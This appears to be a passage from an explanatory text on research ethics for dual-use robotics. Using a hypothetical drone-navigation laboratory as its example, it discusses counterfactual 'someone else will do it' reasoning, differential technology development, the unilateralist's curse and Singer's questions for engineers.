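The claim is weaker when nobody has published yet, because "someone else" may take a long time. In *Differential Technology Development*, the researcher Anders Sandberg discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability. But in one of Sandberg's examples, centuries passed between Leonardo da Vinci imagining flight with a rotating screw and anyone building a helicopter. Even a two-year delay to the navigation software might give towns near a front line time to install defences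 that don't depend on jamming.

Wen (2024), in *Differential technology development*, a guide for engineers, quotes Bostrom's point that the outcome depends on who develops a technology and in what circumstances, as well as when. A rival might keep the software for one army, or release it without safeguards. This can be a reason for a laboratory to go first, but only if it is more careful than its rivals.

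A prediction that someone else will publish can also be self-fulfilling. Five laboratories might all prefer that nobody published, yet all publish because each expects another to and wants to avoid coming second.

People also misjudge their rivals. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion. He correctly suspected that other scientists were finding the same thing, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which helped start Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led bomb programme, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

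Even when the prediction is right, it can't excuse an act by itself, because it removes one objection to the project without giving any reason to do it. If someone else would have released the same software on the same day, the laboratory's release causes no extra harm or good. If the laboratory discounts the attacks because they would have happened anyway, it must discount the rescues too.

The argument that someone else will do the work anyway doesn't remove the main objection for anyone who objects to complicity as well as to bad results. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who badly needs a job and is offered one in a laboratory for chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work more eagerly. If only results count, he should accept. Williams thought this reasoning missed something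 important, because it matters to George what he himself does with his life.

### Choosing what to develop first

If timing matters, researchers can try to make protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. Bostrom set out this idea, known as differential technology development, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) presented it as a principle for governing innovation in *Differential technology development*, and they call it "risk-sensitive innovation" in the peer-reviewed version. Their model is clean energy, where governments couldn't simply ban fossil fuels, but years of investment made solar power cheap enough to compete.

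Sandberg, one of the co-authors, distinguishes three kinds of protective technology, and the navigation laboratory could work on any of them. A safety technology changes the risky technology itself, for example by limiting where the drone can fly. A defensive technology reduces the damage without changing the risky technology, like a detector that warns people of approaching drones. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk. For example, the laboratory could develop drones that navigate by printed markers on the walls. These would suit a warehouse or a working mine, where staff can put markers up in advance, but they would be no use to an attacker, or to rescuers in a building that has just collapsed.

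Sandberg thinks speeding up protective technology deserves more investigation, especially since attempts to hold back dangerous technology have a mixed record. Bans tend to fail when people badly want a technology and can develop it cheaply and in secret. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, partly because code is so easy to copy. Navigation software is also easy to copy. Sandberg also notes that restrictions affect researchers more than criminals, because researchers work openly and need funding. A rule against publishing might therefore slow the field without stopping anyone who already had the code.

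The approach depends on knowing which technologies are dangerous, and experts can get this badly wrong. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces reflect radio waves. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, so he published it, and American engineers used it to design stealth aircraft. Sandberg expects prediction to be easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, as with a nuclear bomb, and harder for general-purpose technologies. Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, conclude only that anticipating effects and changing the timing are "sometimes viable".

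Differential technology development is more useful for a drone detector than for a walking controller, because a walking controller could help almost any robot do almost anything. A funder can also apply it more easily than a single laboratory can, because a funder can compare many projects and pay for the ones that reduce the others' risks.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five laboratories finish similar navigation software at about the same time. All want to do good, and each decides alone whether to publish. If even one publishes, everyone has the software, so the most optimistic laboratory in effect decides for all five. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

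In their model, a release has a true value, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each laboratory estimates that value with some random error and publishes if its estimate is positive. If each has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking that a harmful release is good, the chance that at least one of *N* laboratories publishes is

$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$

If a release has a true value of −1, where 1 is the standard deviation of estimation errors, each laboratory has about a 16% chance of mistakenly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one laboratory makes this mistake and releases it rises to about 50% with four laboratories, 58% with five and 82% with ten, even though none of them is reckless or biased. Real laboratories read the same papers and talk to each other, so their errors are less independent than the model assumes and the effect is probably smaller.

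The unilateralist's curse also shows why "someone else will do it" does not justify going ahead. If ten laboratories could publish a result, each can truthfully say that another will probably publish it, even if publishing is a mistake they could avoid by coordinating.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The laboratories could share their evidence, although that can be risky if the evidence is dangerous. If they can't communicate, each can allow for the fact that its decision to publish only matters when all the others have decided against publishing, which suggests that its estimate is too optimistic. Under the model's assumptions, four laboratories should each publish only if they estimate the value at more than 1, rather than more than 0. This cuts the chance of releasing the harmful software from about 50% to 9%. If the software's true value were +1, there would still be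 a 94% chance that at least one laboratory published it.

They could also vote, or publish only if they think a majority of the others would agree. It isn't obvious who should vote. The navigation laboratories are easy to identify, but the people the drones might attack have more at stake. A group can also decide by consensus, as American microbiologists did in 1974, when they paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference could discuss safety. The conference met in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

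Restraint can be a mistake too. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that people who defied their peers have often done good, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War. They suspect that people remember such successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone and observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* replies more narrowly that the curse doesn't affect every group, because people who understand it can correct for it.

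The same mathematics works in favour of protective technology. Sandberg points out that if ten funders consider paying for a drone detector and nine wrongly turn it down, the tenth can still pay for it. A laboratory therefore has more reason to consult its rivals before releasing the navigation software than before releasing a defence against it.

### Harms that build up slowly

Risk scoring works best when somebody misuses a particular product and hurts somebody else. It works poorly for gradual changes in who holds power. If 200 laboratories each make robots slightly better at walking, gripping or navigating, each could honestly score its own project as low-risk. Together, though, their work may let a ruler replace police officers, who can refuse orders, with robots.

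Righetti and Boulanin's factors include indirect harm and harm to values, so an assessor could mention harm that accumulates across projects. But the assessor would still use the matrix to score one project at a time, and no single project makes much difference. A funder or professional society would have to assess the whole field, as climate scientists add up emissions from cars that are individually harmless.

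The counterfactual formula also handles slow changes poorly, because it treats the harm as temporary: attackers gain a few months before they would have had the software anyway. That may be roughly right for a weapon that both sides soon acquire, but it's wrong if a ruler uses those months to crush an opposition that never recovers. The laboratory could add a term for permanent effects but would have very little evidence for the number.

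### Singer's questions

A researcher who distrusts both the matrix and the formula can instead start by answering questions, which is simpler. In *The Ethics Of Killer Apps* (2010), P. W. Singer, who studies how technology changes war, complained that, unlike a young doctor, a robotics student who wanted to act ethically had no professional code to turn to. He listed six sets of questions for people in the field. The answers below are for the navigation laboratory.

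| Singer's question, shortened | What the laboratory would have to consider |
|---|---|
| Whose money should one take or refuse? | Whether a military funder would expect the image-matching module |
| What should one design in, limit or leave out? | Whether rescuers need long outdoor flights at all |
| Who should be allowed to buy and use it? | An open release means that anyone can |
| What training or licence should users have? | Whether to require any before giving access |
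| Who is responsible when someone gets hurt? | The laboratory, the drone's builder or its operator |
| Who should own the information it gathers? | What happens to video of the homes it flies past |

The questions don't produce a score, and two honest laboratories could answer them differently. But they are quick to go through, and some cover issues the other methods can miss. For example, a laboratory worried about air strikes might never consider that the police could want its stored video, even if nobody ever armed the drone.

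Singer also quotes Benjamin Kuipers, the computer scientist who refuses all military funding, on how a project can change without any single bad decision. A researcher starts with acceptable work on a defence grant. At the first renewal, the funder asks for a military example in the proposal. Later it wants a military application, and then regular visits to commanders. After ten or twenty years, Kuipers says, the researcher thinks their younger self was naive. A laboratory should ask Singer's questions again at each grant renewal, because it would miss this gradual change if it asked them only at the start of a project.
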